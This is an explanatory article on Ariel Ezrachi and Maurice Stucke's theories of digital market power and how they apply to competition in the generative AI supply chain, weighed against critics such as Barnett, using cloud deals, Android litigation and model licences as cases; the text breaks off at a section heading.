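# Ariel Ezrachi on market concentration and competition in generative AI and foundation models

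## Ezrachi's earlier thesis about super-platforms

Ariel Ezrachi holds the Slaughter and May chair in competition law at Oxford and runs the university's Centre for Competition Law and Policy. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, forbids firms from fixing prices, abusing a dominant position or merging in ways that damage competition. He has written much of his work on digital markets with Maurice Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee and a former antitrust prosecutor at the US Department of Justice. The University of Oxford's *Ariel Ezrachi* page also lists several policy roles, including a seat on the German government's expert committee on competition and AI.

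Ezrachi and his co-author ask whether generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and computer code, will unseat the largest technology firms or make them stronger. A good deal of their writing on AI applies a theory they developed between about 2015 and 2022 in their work on search engines, phones and online shops.

### Foundation models and the AI supply chain

Generative AI products run on foundation models. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks and in many products. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* (2025), contrast it with a narrow model that a bank trains to predict which customers will default on a loan. Unlike the bank's model, a foundation model can talk a customer through a transaction, and the same model can write a poem or pass a biology exam.

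The AI supply chain consists of the layers of business needed to bring such a model to users. Chipmakers supply specialised processors. Cloud providers install the processors in data centres and rent out computing power. Other firms own or gather data. Model developers use the computing power and data to train a foundation model, and application firms build the model into products such as a language-learning app. Layers nearer the chips are called upstream, and those nearer the user downstream. In the competitive benchmark that Stucke and Ezrachi describe, every layer has many rivals, no firm works in more than one layer, and customers can switch between models. They worry when a layer has few suppliers or when one firm operates in several layers (vertical integration).

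Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, opposes early antitrust action on AI but describes the supply chain in nearly the same way. He finds few suppliers of chips and cloud computing, more developers of models, and dozens of firms selling applications, and he attributes the difference mostly to how much capital each layer needs. The disagreement is therefore more about what firms can do with a strong position in the supply chain than about its structure.

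### How a digital market tips

Many digital markets have ended up with one or two leading firms, partly because of economies of scale. A search engine has to index the web whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so its cost per user falls as it grows. Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it, also contribute. For example, buyers attract sellers to a marketplace, and those sellers attract more buyers. Data can add a feedback loop, because a service with more users collects more data, improves faster and so attracts still more users.

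Suppose one search engine handles nine million queries a day and its rival one million, and an obscure question comes up once in every three million queries. The larger engine receives the question three times a day and can record which result people click, while the smaller one receives it about once every three days. The two may be equally good on common questions, but the larger engine will be better on rare ones, so some of the rival's users will switch and the gap in data will widen. The market tips when it has moved so far towards the leader that rivals can no longer catch up. How far this process goes depends on how soon extra data stops helping, which varies by service.

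In an interview that he and Ezrachi gave to ProMarket (2016), Stucke conceded that search looks easy to enter by the usual tests, because it is free to users and a rival is one click away. He objected that authorities who apply only those tests miss the effects of data. Ezrachi added that few people use several search engines and that many stay with the default on their browser or phone. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) finds scale economies and network effects at every level of the AI supply chain, including data and foundation models. These effects make tipping possible in AI, but they do not show how close a given layer is to tipping.

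### Super-platforms, frenemies and digital butlers

In *Virtual Competition*, Ezrachi and Stucke (2016) argued that online markets are less competitive than they look. They worried that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without an agreement between sellers, and that sellers could use personal data to find the moment and price at which each customer could be persuaded to buy. A whole part of the book covers "frenemies", firms that both depend on and compete with each other. The frenemy argument is the one they later applied to AI.

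It centres on the super-platform, their term for a dominant online gateway on which both consumers and suppliers depend. Price (2016) illustrates the idea with Uber in *The Web Taketh Away*, a review of the book for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Uber reaches its riders through phones, and Apple and Google control the operating systems of nearly all phones. As long as neither company sells rides, both gain from having Uber on their platforms. If Apple were to enter the ride business, it could use its control of the phone to hinder Uber. Stucke later made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), saying that Uber was busy fighting local taxi commissions while two other companies held its "oxygen supply". He also cited Disconnect, an anti-tracking app that Google removed from its app store.

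The book's chapter on personal assistants extends the argument to a product that barely existed in 2016. In a post drawn from the book, Oxford Law Blogs' *The Rise of the Machines* (2016), Ezrachi and Stucke describe a "digital butler" that answers questions, buys things and runs the house. A person who relies on the butler stops comparing prices and reading independent reviews, and so no longer sees other options. The butler's owner can then favour affiliated sellers and make the rest harder to find, and each request gives it more data about the person. In a later article on such assistants, Stucke and Ezrachi point out that the super-platform, rather than the user, pays for the butler and controls the data and the algorithms.

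Ezrachi told ProMarket that he was speaking "in future terms", and the future he described was slow to arrive. Facebook's M, one of the assistants in the 2016 post, closed within two years. But by late 2026 Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, was describing agents that act on a user's behalf as a mass-market product, and warning that one firm or a handful could come to control them. His list of such agents includes Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. The gateway that Ezrachi and Stucke foresaw has arrived, though some of the firms that control it, such as OpenAI, were nowhere near dominant when the two were writing.

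Price was not persuaded by the book as a whole. He objected that the big online firms were not behaving as though they had great market power, since online markets had become more competitive and Amazon earned a lower net profit margin than Walmart. He thought the argument remained speculation without a way to tell real restraint from a temporary strategy.

### The squeeze on suppliers

In *Looking Up in the Data-Driven Economy*, Stucke and Ezrachi (2017) in effect argue that enforcers focus too narrowly on price. Enforcers look "down" at what consumers pay, and see cheap books and free search. The paper says they should also look "up" at the authors, photographers, publishers and websites that supply the super-platform.

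Amazon is their example of a dominant buyer, or monopsonist. The textbook case is the only factory in a town, which can set wages because workers have nowhere else to go. In a competitive book trade, publishers can use the rivalry between booksellers to get better terms. A bookseller that controls most of the sales can push down what it pays publishers, and it need not pass the saving on to readers. The Authors Guild complained that Amazon often removed the "buy" buttons from the titles of publishers that refused its terms. Others complained that it sold e-books below cost to drive out rivals and raise prices later. The Justice Department, which heard these complaints around its 2012 e-books case against Apple, called the below-cost theory speculative and pointed to a new competitor, Barnes & Noble's Nook e-reader. Nook's sales then fell from $933 million in 2012 to $192 million in 2016.

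Those figures show that the department relied on the wrong rival, but not why the Nook failed. A worse product would have produced the same decline. Stucke and Ezrachi also cite a survey in which full-time authors' writing income fell 30 percent between 2009 and 2015, from $25,000 to $17,500, but many things besides Amazon could have caused that. Their complaint that Amazon pays authors by the page while readers pay for the whole book is weaker than it sounds, since the scheme covered books that readers borrowed through Amazon's subscription and lending programmes, not copies they bought. On the other side, Barnett cites 2017 research showing that Amazon had kept its margins on books low for about two decades, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to raise prices once rivals were gone. The research does not settle whether publishers and authors got a fair price. The buy-button complaint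 is the best evidence for the squeeze, because only a buyer of Amazon's size could make that threat.

A super-platform can also hurt suppliers from whom it buys nothing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated allegations that Google copied content from competing websites, presented it as its own, and threatened to drop the sites from its search results when they protested. A site that pays for reviews earns its money from visitors. If Google displays the reviews on its own page, fewer people visit the site, and it has less reason to commission more. The site could keep Google from using its reviews only by losing its place in the search engine that brings it most of its readers. Staff in the FTC's Bureau of Competition concluded in 2012 that this conduct broke the law and recommended a lawsuit, but the commissioners closed the inquiry in January 2013 after Google promised to stop.

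The public knows the staff's view only because the FTC mistakenly gave the *Wall Street Journal* part of the report. The newspaper received only the even-numbered pages, so the missing pages may contain qualifications. Stucke and Ezrachi acknowledge this and print the company's reply, in which Google said that both FTC case teams had ultimately seen no need for action "on search display and ranking". That statement does not address the alleged copying. On the remaining issues, Google said only that it had made the changes it agreed with the FTC. No court ever tested the allegation, and Stucke and Ezrachi go further than the record supports when they call the copying "theft".

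Although Barnett sees little ground for antitrust action against AI partnerships, his view supports the underlying worry. He considers AI developers' unlicensed use of copyrighted work the more likely market failure and proposes stronger copyright as the remedy.

### From prices to innovation

Ezrachi and Stucke (2022) recall in *Toxic Innovation in the Digital Economy* that they were optimistic about innovation when the European Commission asked them to study it in late 2017. The Commission published their findings in September 2020 (University of Oxford, *Digitalisation and its impact on innovation*, 2020). By the time of their book *How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation* (2022), they were no longer optimistic. The "Tech Barons" of the title are Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft.

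The book relies on a distinction from business research between sustaining and disruptive innovation. A sustaining innovation improves an existing kind of product along familiar lines. In a background note for the OECD, Larouche (2015) gives the examples of the DVD and then Blu-ray, which were better ways to watch films at home than the video recorder. A disruptive innovation changes the terms on which firms compete. It tends to come from a direction that established firms are not watching, so it can topple even well-run ones. Ezrachi and Stucke also ask who gains from an innovation. A sustaining innovation may improve a service for its users, or it may only make the service better at extracting money and attention from them.

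Between 2017 and 2022, the harm Ezrachi and Stucke describe shifted from suppliers receiving too little to products never reaching the public. They argue that the Tech Barons can see threats early. Facebook, for example, bought Onavo, a firm whose software let it track what people did on their phones, and used the data in deciding to buy WhatsApp. The Tech Barons can then refuse a newcomer access, copy its product, make it work badly with theirs, or buy it. They can also influence users by making their own products effortless to reach and a rival's tedious to reach. Ezrachi and Stucke contrast Amazon's Buy Box, the button that completes a purchase, with the trouble of installing an app from outside the official store. They write in *The Darker Sides of Digital Platform Innovation* that a newcomer that expects such tactics may steer its inventions into areas the Tech Barons have not yet entered.

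This is the most ambitious part of the theory and the hardest to check, because nobody can count inventions that were never made. The evidence consists of individual cases. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Beware of the Toxic Innovation* lists Disconnect, Sonos, which had to limit speakers that worked with several digital assistants, and WhatsApp and the navigation app Waze, which the Tech Barons bought. Disconnect and Sonos fit the theory well. WhatsApp and Waze both survived under their new owners, so any loss lies in what they might have become as independent rivals. Judges have been wary of such reasoning. In *Innovation Misunderstood*, Stucke and Ezrachi accuse a US appeals court of "simplistic assumptions" about innovation in its 2023 ruling in New York's case against Meta.

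### Does digital dominance last?

Barnett argues that digital leaders regularly fall, and suddenly, which would mean that enforcers can wait. Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones, and Palm led in handheld computers, until the iPhone of 2007 and the Android phones that followed made all three insignificant. Cisco was the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, and hardly anyone now counts it among the technology giants. Facebook has lost young users to TikTok. In Barnett's view, long calm periods end when a new technology arrives, and the platforms have brought prices down in the meantime.

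Stucke and Ezrachi accept that most firms don't last long. They cite one study in which half of all listed US companies had disappeared within about ten and a half years of going public, and another that counted 209 failed platforms over two decades, with average lives of between roughly five and seven years. They therefore find it remarkable that the same five firms have survived. They attribute this to each firm's control of an ecosystem, a set of linked markets and services such as a phone system, an app store, a search engine and a cloud business. A firm with an ecosystem that loses ground in one market can use its data, cash and default settings elsewhere to recover, while a firm with one product can lose everything when that product ages. They use the term "ecosystem power" for the resulting ability to set terms, entry conditions and the direction of innovation across all those markets.

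The survey Barnett cites for Facebook's decline supports Stucke and Ezrachi. The share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 to 32 percent between 2014–15 and 2022, but the share using Instagram, which Meta also owns, rose from 52 to 62 percent. Nokia and BlackBerry, for their part, lost out to Apple and Google. Stucke and Ezrachi are less convincing when they point to Meta's share price, which rose by more than 20 percent the day after a hostile Senate hearing in early 2024. Investors pay for expected profits, which a popular product can bring even if it isn't entrenched.

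The distinction between a market and an ecosystem doesn't explain away the example of the phone makers either. BlackBerry had its own operating system, messaging service and app store, but they did not save it. Today's ecosystems are much larger, and size may be the deciding factor, but then the claim is one of degree and only time can test it. Barnett also notes that ecosystems compete with each other. Aoki suggests tracking several indicators together, including entry, switching, changes in market leadership and access to essential inputs, and adjusting their weights as the technology changes. This would at least make both sides' claims testable.

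Generative AI is the first technology since the smartphone that could plausibly displace the five, as the iPhone displaced Nokia. Stucke and Ezrachi, working from the facts as of 2024, therefore ask whether the forces that tipped search and social networks also operate in the AI supply chain, so that a few firms will take most of it. They also ask whether AI will disrupt the existing ecosystems or their owners will absorb it. The answer to the first question doesn't determine the answer to the second. The market for models could tip to a newcomer, which would leave it concentrated but weaken the five. Or dozens of developers could keep competing while the five decide whose models reach people through their phones, search engines and office software.

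## Chips, cloud and the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership

In *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, Stucke and Ezrachi start with computing power, because nobody can train a foundation model without it. Specialised chips are scarce, and most come from one company, Nvidia. A developer that cannot buy enough of them has to rent computing power from a cloud provider, and three firms lead that business. The same three invest in developers, who spend much of the money on the investor's cloud. The cloud provider then supplies a firm whose models compete with its own, and can raise that firm's costs.

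### Scarce chips and three clouds

Stucke and Ezrachi put Nvidia's share of the supply of accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, at an estimated 80 percent as of 2024. Demand exceeded supply that year, and some chips were moved in armoured cars. A supplier that dominant influences which companies can compete and what they pay for chips. Enforcers were examining whether Nvidia punished customers who also bought from its rivals.

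For cloud computing, the article relies on estimated worldwide market shares from 2021, which were 39 percent for Amazon, 21 percent for Microsoft and 7 percent for Google. These figures predate ChatGPT and cover all rented computing, not only AI. Alibaba had 10 percent, more than Google, so "three firms dominate" fits the market outside China better than the world market. The months that AI developers were waiting for time on cloud servers are better evidence of a bottleneck.

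By late 2026 the biggest developers had more alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reviews the prospectus for the planned stock market listing of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia and AMD, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Barnett cites a June 2025 news report that Google had persuaded OpenAI to use TPUs as well. In October 2025 OpenAI announced deals for AMD processors and for its own chips, designed with Broadcom. Much of Nvidia's new competition therefore comes from the cloud providers, as Stucke and Ezrachi expected. They feared that the Tech Barons would come to dominate chips too.

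There are also more sellers of computing power. OpenAI signed agreements with Oracle in June 2024 and with CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud, in March 2025. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX.

Few firms can afford to join the Tech Barons, which spent over $100 billion on capital projects, mainly for AI, in the first half of 2024. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion buying computing in the second quarter of 2026, and Forlini puts its future commitments at between $542 billion and $567 billion.

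### Investments that return as cloud revenue

Microsoft had reportedly invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023. Stucke and Ezrachi, writing in 2024, also report investments in Anthropic of more than $2 billion by Google and more than $4 billion by Amazon. They conclude that Microsoft has the upper hand over OpenAI, and quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella: "We are below them, above them, around them." Nadella added that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to carry on.

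Nadella was speaking in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's customers wanted to know whether their AI services would survive, which gave Nadella a reason to play down how much Microsoft needed OpenAI. Microsoft now needs OpenAI's business. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. OpenAI also plans to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). The dependence is still unequal, because Microsoft could survive losing 11 percent of its revenue, while OpenAI can't run ChatGPT without computing power.

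Stucke and Ezrachi have weaker evidence that OpenAI would favour Microsoft over other customers. They asked Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, about the partnership, and it answered that OpenAI had committed to make Microsoft its "preferred partner for commercializing new AI technologies". The phrase comes from the companies' first announcement, in July 2019, but Copilot attributed it to a "third phase" of the partnership, which it dated to 2021. The companies announced the third phase in January 2023.

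Stucke and Ezrachi infer that OpenAI would side with Microsoft against a developer with a competing product. OpenAI has since been less loyal than they inferred. It agreed in June 2024 to supply ChatGPT to Apple, and a year later, according to a news report that Barnett cites, it was undercutting Microsoft's prices to business customers. Microsoft (2026) describes itself as OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" in the terms it published on 27 April 2026, and does not use the older phrase. OpenAI's wording in *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* is the same.

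### How a supplier can raise a rival's costs

A firm can weaken a competitor by making something the competitor needs more expensive, slower or worse. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

To take an invented example, suppose an independent developer has 100 customers who each pay $15 a month. For each customer, it pays a cloud provider $8 for computing power and spends $6 on everything else, which leaves $1 of profit. The computing power costs the provider $5 to supply, so it earns $3 per customer. The provider then raises its charge to $10. The developer raises its price to $17 to keep its $1 of profit, and 40 customers leave. Suppose the provider also sells an equally good model for $15, at a cost of $5 for computing power and $6 for everything else. It earns $4 from each customer who switches to its model.

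| What happens | Provider's profit from the developer | Profit from its own model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge stays at $8 | 100 × $3 = $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Charge rises to $10; provider has no model of its own | 60 × $5 = $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Charge rises to $10; all 40 switch to the provider's model | 60 × $5 = $300 | 40 × $4 = $160 | $460 |
| Charge rises to $10; developer moves to another cloud at the old price | $0 | $0 | $0 |

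The price increase is profitable only if the provider sells a competing model and the developer has no better alternative. The provider could get a similar result without raising the price, by making the developer wait for chips. In the prospectus that Forlini examined, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about its business that help them compete. But companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that any supplier has done this.

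Barnett thinks such cases need specific proof. He draws on the Chicago school, scholars who challenged older antitrust doctrine from the 1950s onwards. They argued that a monopolist in one layer gains no extra profit by expanding into the next, because it can already collect the full monopoly profit through the price it charges in the first. Barnett accepts an exception where a firm shuts out a rival at least as efficient as itself. His example is Microsoft's treatment of Netscape, which pioneered the web browser. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows at no extra charge and used near-exclusive contracts to keep Netscape away from the main channels to users. The developer in the illustration meets Barnett's condition, because its other costs equal the provider's.

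### Does the benchmark count efficiency as harm?

Stucke and Ezrachi's one-layer benchmark, read literally, treats every integrated firm as a departure from competition, even one that lowers prices. The developer in the illustration pays $8 for computing that costs $5 to provide, then adds its own margin. A firm that owned both the cloud and the model would bear only the $5 cost, so it could charge less than $15 and still make money. Economists call the stacked margins double marginalisation, and eliminating it is a standard argument for vertical integration.

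Restricting firms to one layer can also reduce the number of competitors in a layer. Developers have an alternative to Nvidia because Amazon and Google moved into chips with Trainium and TPUs. Anthropic is also integrating. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease computing for $125.2 billion over five years from partners who secure and manage the data centres. It aims to depend less on suppliers that compete with it.

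Stucke and Ezrachi's argument is more qualified than their benchmark. They see the danger where a powerful firm extends from an already concentrated layer into others, and they accept that policy must weigh efficiency against keeping markets open. Barnett's account of the personal computer's history gives the benchmark some support. Before the IBM PC, computer makers mostly sold complete systems, which left little room for independent suppliers of parts. The PC's separate components let firms such as Intel and Microsoft enter one layer at a time. But an integrated firm does not necessarily make entry harder. The benchmark cannot distinguish integration to cut costs from integration to shut out rivals, and that distinction matters a good deal for a remedy as drastic as structural separation.

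### The division-of-labour defence

Barnett sees the partnerships as an efficient division of labour. OpenAI is good at developing models, while Microsoft has money and data centres. He doubts that venture capital funds would have paid for a project so expensive and so likely to lose money. He cites estimates that even DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot reportedly cost a few million dollars, spent about $500 million including development and infrastructure. Without Microsoft, Barnett argues, OpenAI "might still be a relatively unknown startup". He asks critics to show how independent developers could otherwise have entered the market about as quickly. He warns that if enforcers obstruct such deals, only the large platforms may be able to build models.

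Barnett also points out that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI's competitors, including Mistral and Inflection. Between July 2019 and December 2025, the 13 large technology firms he examined took 648 stakes in AI firms, mostly makers of applications and tools. He compares this to hedging, since nobody knows which layer will earn the profits. IBM pioneered the PC, for instance, but much of the value ended up with Intel and Microsoft. However, a count of stakes doesn't show their size. In his data, Microsoft was the only investor in a $10 billion OpenAI round in 2023, while most of the other companies' rounds raised less than $1 billion from all investors combined.

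The financing argument is convincing for OpenAI's early years. It is weaker for a developer like Anthropic, which had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Barnett's account and Stucke and Ezrachi's can also both be true of the same deal, which may get a developer into the market and later make it hard for the developer to leave its supplier.

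### What the authorities concluded

In January 2024 the FTC issued compulsory requests for information about the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud providers had obtained revenue-sharing rights and some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff warned that the deals could make switching more expensive and give the providers sensitive information, but they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

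In March 2025, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. The CMA found that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. The CMA had already closed its reviews of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic on jurisdictional grounds. None of these decisions settled whether the partnerships harm competition.

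The CMA did reach that question for Inflection. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology in March 2024. The CMA treated the deal as a merger and cleared it that September because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Barnett attributes such deals to the heavy financing that developers need. But Inflection was an independent developer that Microsoft had helped to fund, and its founders ended up working for Microsoft, so it is a poor example of a partnership helping a newcomer stay in the market.

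### Exclusivity, control and the cost of leaving

Choosing between the two readings requires knowing whether a developer may deal with other cloud providers, whether its investor can direct its decisions, and how much it would cost to leave. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts contain some of this information.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is now largely non-exclusive. At first OpenAI could use only Azure. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced that restriction with a right of first refusal on new computing contracts, which it gave up in October 2025. Barnett, working from facts up to December 2025, therefore calls the relationship non-exclusive. This was slightly early, because Microsoft announced only in April 2026 that OpenAI could serve all its products through any cloud, and that Microsoft's own licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, "will now be non-exclusive". As Foley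 (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds by then. OpenAI's products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft will also keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

Formal control is also limited. Barnett describes Microsoft as a minority owner of OpenAI without voting rights. Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. At Anthropic, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote after the listing, and a trust with no financial interest will elect most of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also provides for non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners".

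But an investor can have influence without votes. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. Amazon's ownership cap of 12 percent and Google's of 14.99 percent offer limited protection because each investor can waive its own cap.

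Stucke and Ezrachi's best current evidence is what it would cost Anthropic to leave its cloud suppliers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner reports that it can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the total higher, at $389.9 billion or more, but includes the SpaceX deals, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

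Anthropic spent years building software to spread its work across different chips and clouds. It can therefore move work from Amazon to Google fairly easily, but it would still owe Amazon the minimum payment in their contract, so even a non-exclusive contract can be very expensive to leave.

Long commitments also serve legitimate business purposes. They reduce the large risk a cloud provider takes when it builds data centres for one customer, and they secure capacity for the customer that might otherwise go to someone else. The contracts would raise more concern if a provider served its own models first during a shortage while Anthropic kept paying. Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft gives it some protection against this, because Anthropic can cancel the parts that cover capacity Microsoft fails to deliver.

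## Android, app developers and dependence on a few models

Model developers depend on a few cloud providers, and the firms that build AI products depend on a few model developers. Stucke and Ezrachi fear that the owners of the leading models will offer these firms generous terms until the firms can no longer leave, and then tighten the terms. They cite Android, the phone operating system that Google bought in 2005, as a precedent.

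### The Venus Flytrap

Stucke and Ezrachi use the name "Venus flytrap" for a strategy in which a platform's owner first offers open terms to attract phone makers, app developers, advertisers and users. Once the platform is dominant, the owner imposes fees and conditions that these groups would have refused earlier.

Android was open-source software that any manufacturer could put on its phones, and it came to run on about 75 percent of the world's mobile devices. In Stucke and Ezrachi's account, Google then took advantage of the companies that had come to depend on it. Phone makers needed Google's app store because few people would buy a phone without it. To get the store, they had to use Google's version of Android and pre-install Google's search engine, browser and other apps instead of competitors' products. App developers paid Google a commission of 15 to 30 percent, and Google allegedly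 made them hand over their users' personal data.

Stucke and Ezrachi take this account from the US government's "successful monopolization action" against Google. The government won that case in August 2024, but on narrower grounds. A year earlier, in *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*, Judge Amit Mehta (2023) had ruled for Google on the claims about its compatibility terms and its management of open-source Android, which the government no longer defended. The claims about exclusive agreements went to trial. Mehta's description of the contracts also differs from Stucke and Ezrachi's on one point. The contract that required Google's apps also allowed phone makers to add a rival search app. The exclusivity came from a separate contract, under which Google shared its advertising revenue with phone makers and carriers that pre-installed no other search engine.

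The European Commission had challenged all these terms in 2018. A lower court annulled the part of its decision about revenue sharing. In *Google Android* (2 July 2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, upheld most of the decision, with a fine of €4.125 billion.

McKeown (2025) recounts in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* that Google removed the game Fortnite from its app store after the game's maker, Epic, had hidden code in the app to get around Google's billing system. Epic sued in the United States and won. The appeal court held that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in distributing Android apps and in billing for in-app purchases, according to JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google* (2025).

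| Google's practice | What the courts decided |
|---|---|
| Phone makers had to pre-install Search and Chrome to get the app store | EU: illegal (upheld July 2026) |
| Phone makers could not sell devices with unapproved versions of Android | EU: illegal (upheld July 2026). US: judgment for Google, unopposed (August 2023) |
| Google shared revenue with firms that pre-installed no rival search engine | EU: finding annulled (2022). US: government won on exclusive search agreements (August 2024) |
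| Google controlled app distribution and billing on Android | US: illegal monopolies (upheld July 2025) |
| Apps had to hand over users' personal data | Alleged only; no ruling in these cases |

British developers also sued Google over its app store and sought more than £1 billion. Law360's *Google To Pay £260M To End UK Play Store Collective Action* reports that Google agreed to pay £260 million, so the case ended without a finding against the company.

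The rulings show that Google used its control of Android to protect its search engine and its app store. They offer weaker support for the flytrap's timing, because the courts did not establish that Google waited until Android was dominant to impose the unlawful terms. The European judgment also sets a less demanding standard than Barnett's test, since the court held that the Commission did not have to prove in every case that the terms could shut out an equally efficient rival. The court also accepted that users tend to stay with the apps that come installed on a new phone.

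The Epic case shows how hard it is to reopen such a system. Siddiqui (2026), in *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*, reports that Google would carry rival app stores in its US store from 22 July 2026, nearly two years after the trial court's injunction. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*, reports that in August the judge gave Google a week to remove the extra taps and warning screens that made those stores harder to install.

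### Building on another company's model

A firm with API access sends its customers' requests to the model owner's servers and gets the model's answers back, but it never sees the model's code, training data or parameters. Stucke and Ezrachi compare such firms to sharecroppers, who work land that belongs to someone else.

They expect app developers to become more dependent on a few models through the same data feedback loop as in search. If many apps send their users' requests to one model, its owner can use those requests to train a better version, which attracts more apps.

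The loop works only if the model's owner trains on what its API customers send. OpenAI stopped doing so by default in March 2023, so the comparison with search was already doubtful when Stucke and Ezrachi were writing. Training has also changed in ways that make ordinary requests less valuable. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a study for the Centre for European Policy, point to the growing use of synthetic data, which AI models generate. DeepSeek, for example, used about 600,000 synthetic examples of reasoning to refine its R1 model. Developers also increasingly train models by having them practise on specially designed tasks. Data from a company's own chatbot or search engine may still give it an advantage, but the company can collect that data without other firms' apps.

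Personalisation is a separate source of lock-in. Stucke and Ezrachi give the example of a ChatGPT feature that lets a teacher say once, instead of in every conversation, that she teaches third-grade science. She could retype that into another chatbot in a few seconds, but a year of conversations is harder to replace, and Küsters and Kullas note that users cannot export their conversations to another provider. App developers are less exposed to this lock-in than ChatGPT users, because they can store their customers' preferences themselves and send them to whichever model they choose.

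Developers do stay with models for other reasons. Küsters and Kullas cite two studies of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In one, Nagle and Yue found that closed models, which cannot be downloaded, handled 80 percent of the text processed each month, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. Users often chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and did better on the usual tests. In the other, Aubakirova and colleagues found that customers tended to stay with the first model that solved their problem. OpenRouter accounts for only about 1 percent of the market, and switching is unusually easy there, so its users' loyalty owes less to technical barriers than to habit, trust or qualities that the tests miss.

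### What the licences forbid

Model owners also restricted what developers could do with a model's output. OpenAI's terms, as Stucke and Ezrachi quote them, barred customers from using output to develop competing AI models. Customers could still use it to build tools that sort or classify data, if they kept those tools private, and to adapt OpenAI's own models. Google told customers not to use its services to develop any machine learning models. Meta let developers download Llama 2 but allowed them to use its output to train only other Llama models.

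These clauses matter because a strong model's answers are useful training material for a weaker one. A start-up that has collected thousands of good answers from ChatGPT could use them to build its own model at much lower cost if the contract allowed it.

Stucke and Ezrachi go too far, however, when they conclude that developers "cannot disrupt" the owners' models or build models that compete with their products. OpenAI's clause restricted one source of training data but did not stop a customer from training a competing model on other data, or from selling an app that competed with one of OpenAI's. Google's wording was broader and fits their reading better. Terms also do not always tighten as a model becomes more widely used. In July 2024 Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allowed developers to train other models on the model's output if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

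### How open is an open model?

Stucke and Ezrachi are sceptical that downloadable models free app developers from dependence on a few companies. They cite computer scientists who accuse companies of "open-washing", or presenting largely closed systems as open. Meta called Llama 2 open source but did not publish its training data or training code. Outsiders could run the model but could not reproduce it or check what had gone into it. Other companies kept their best models entirely closed. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever defended this by arguing that powerful models could do great harm in the wrong hands, and Stucke and Ezrachi accept that safety can justify some secrecy.

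The missing data and code matter less for lock-in than for scrutiny. A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on any suitable computer, and the owner can't slow it down, raise its price or withdraw it. The owner can still keep the next version closed, which leaves the firm with an ageing model. Some developers have released more than Meta did. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, has published everything needed to train its OLMo models.

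Stucke and Ezrachi also warn that a flaw in a popular model reaches everyone who uses a product built on it. If the model is biased against some group of job applicants, for example, the recruitment tools that rely on it may all share that bias. The model's owner largely controls its safety but can leave much of the risk with the firms that built the tools. Releasing the model openly does not remove this danger, since thousands of firms may download the same flawed copy, while the owner of a closed model can at least correct it for all its customers at once. The damage is limited when firms use a variety of models.

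### The AI app store

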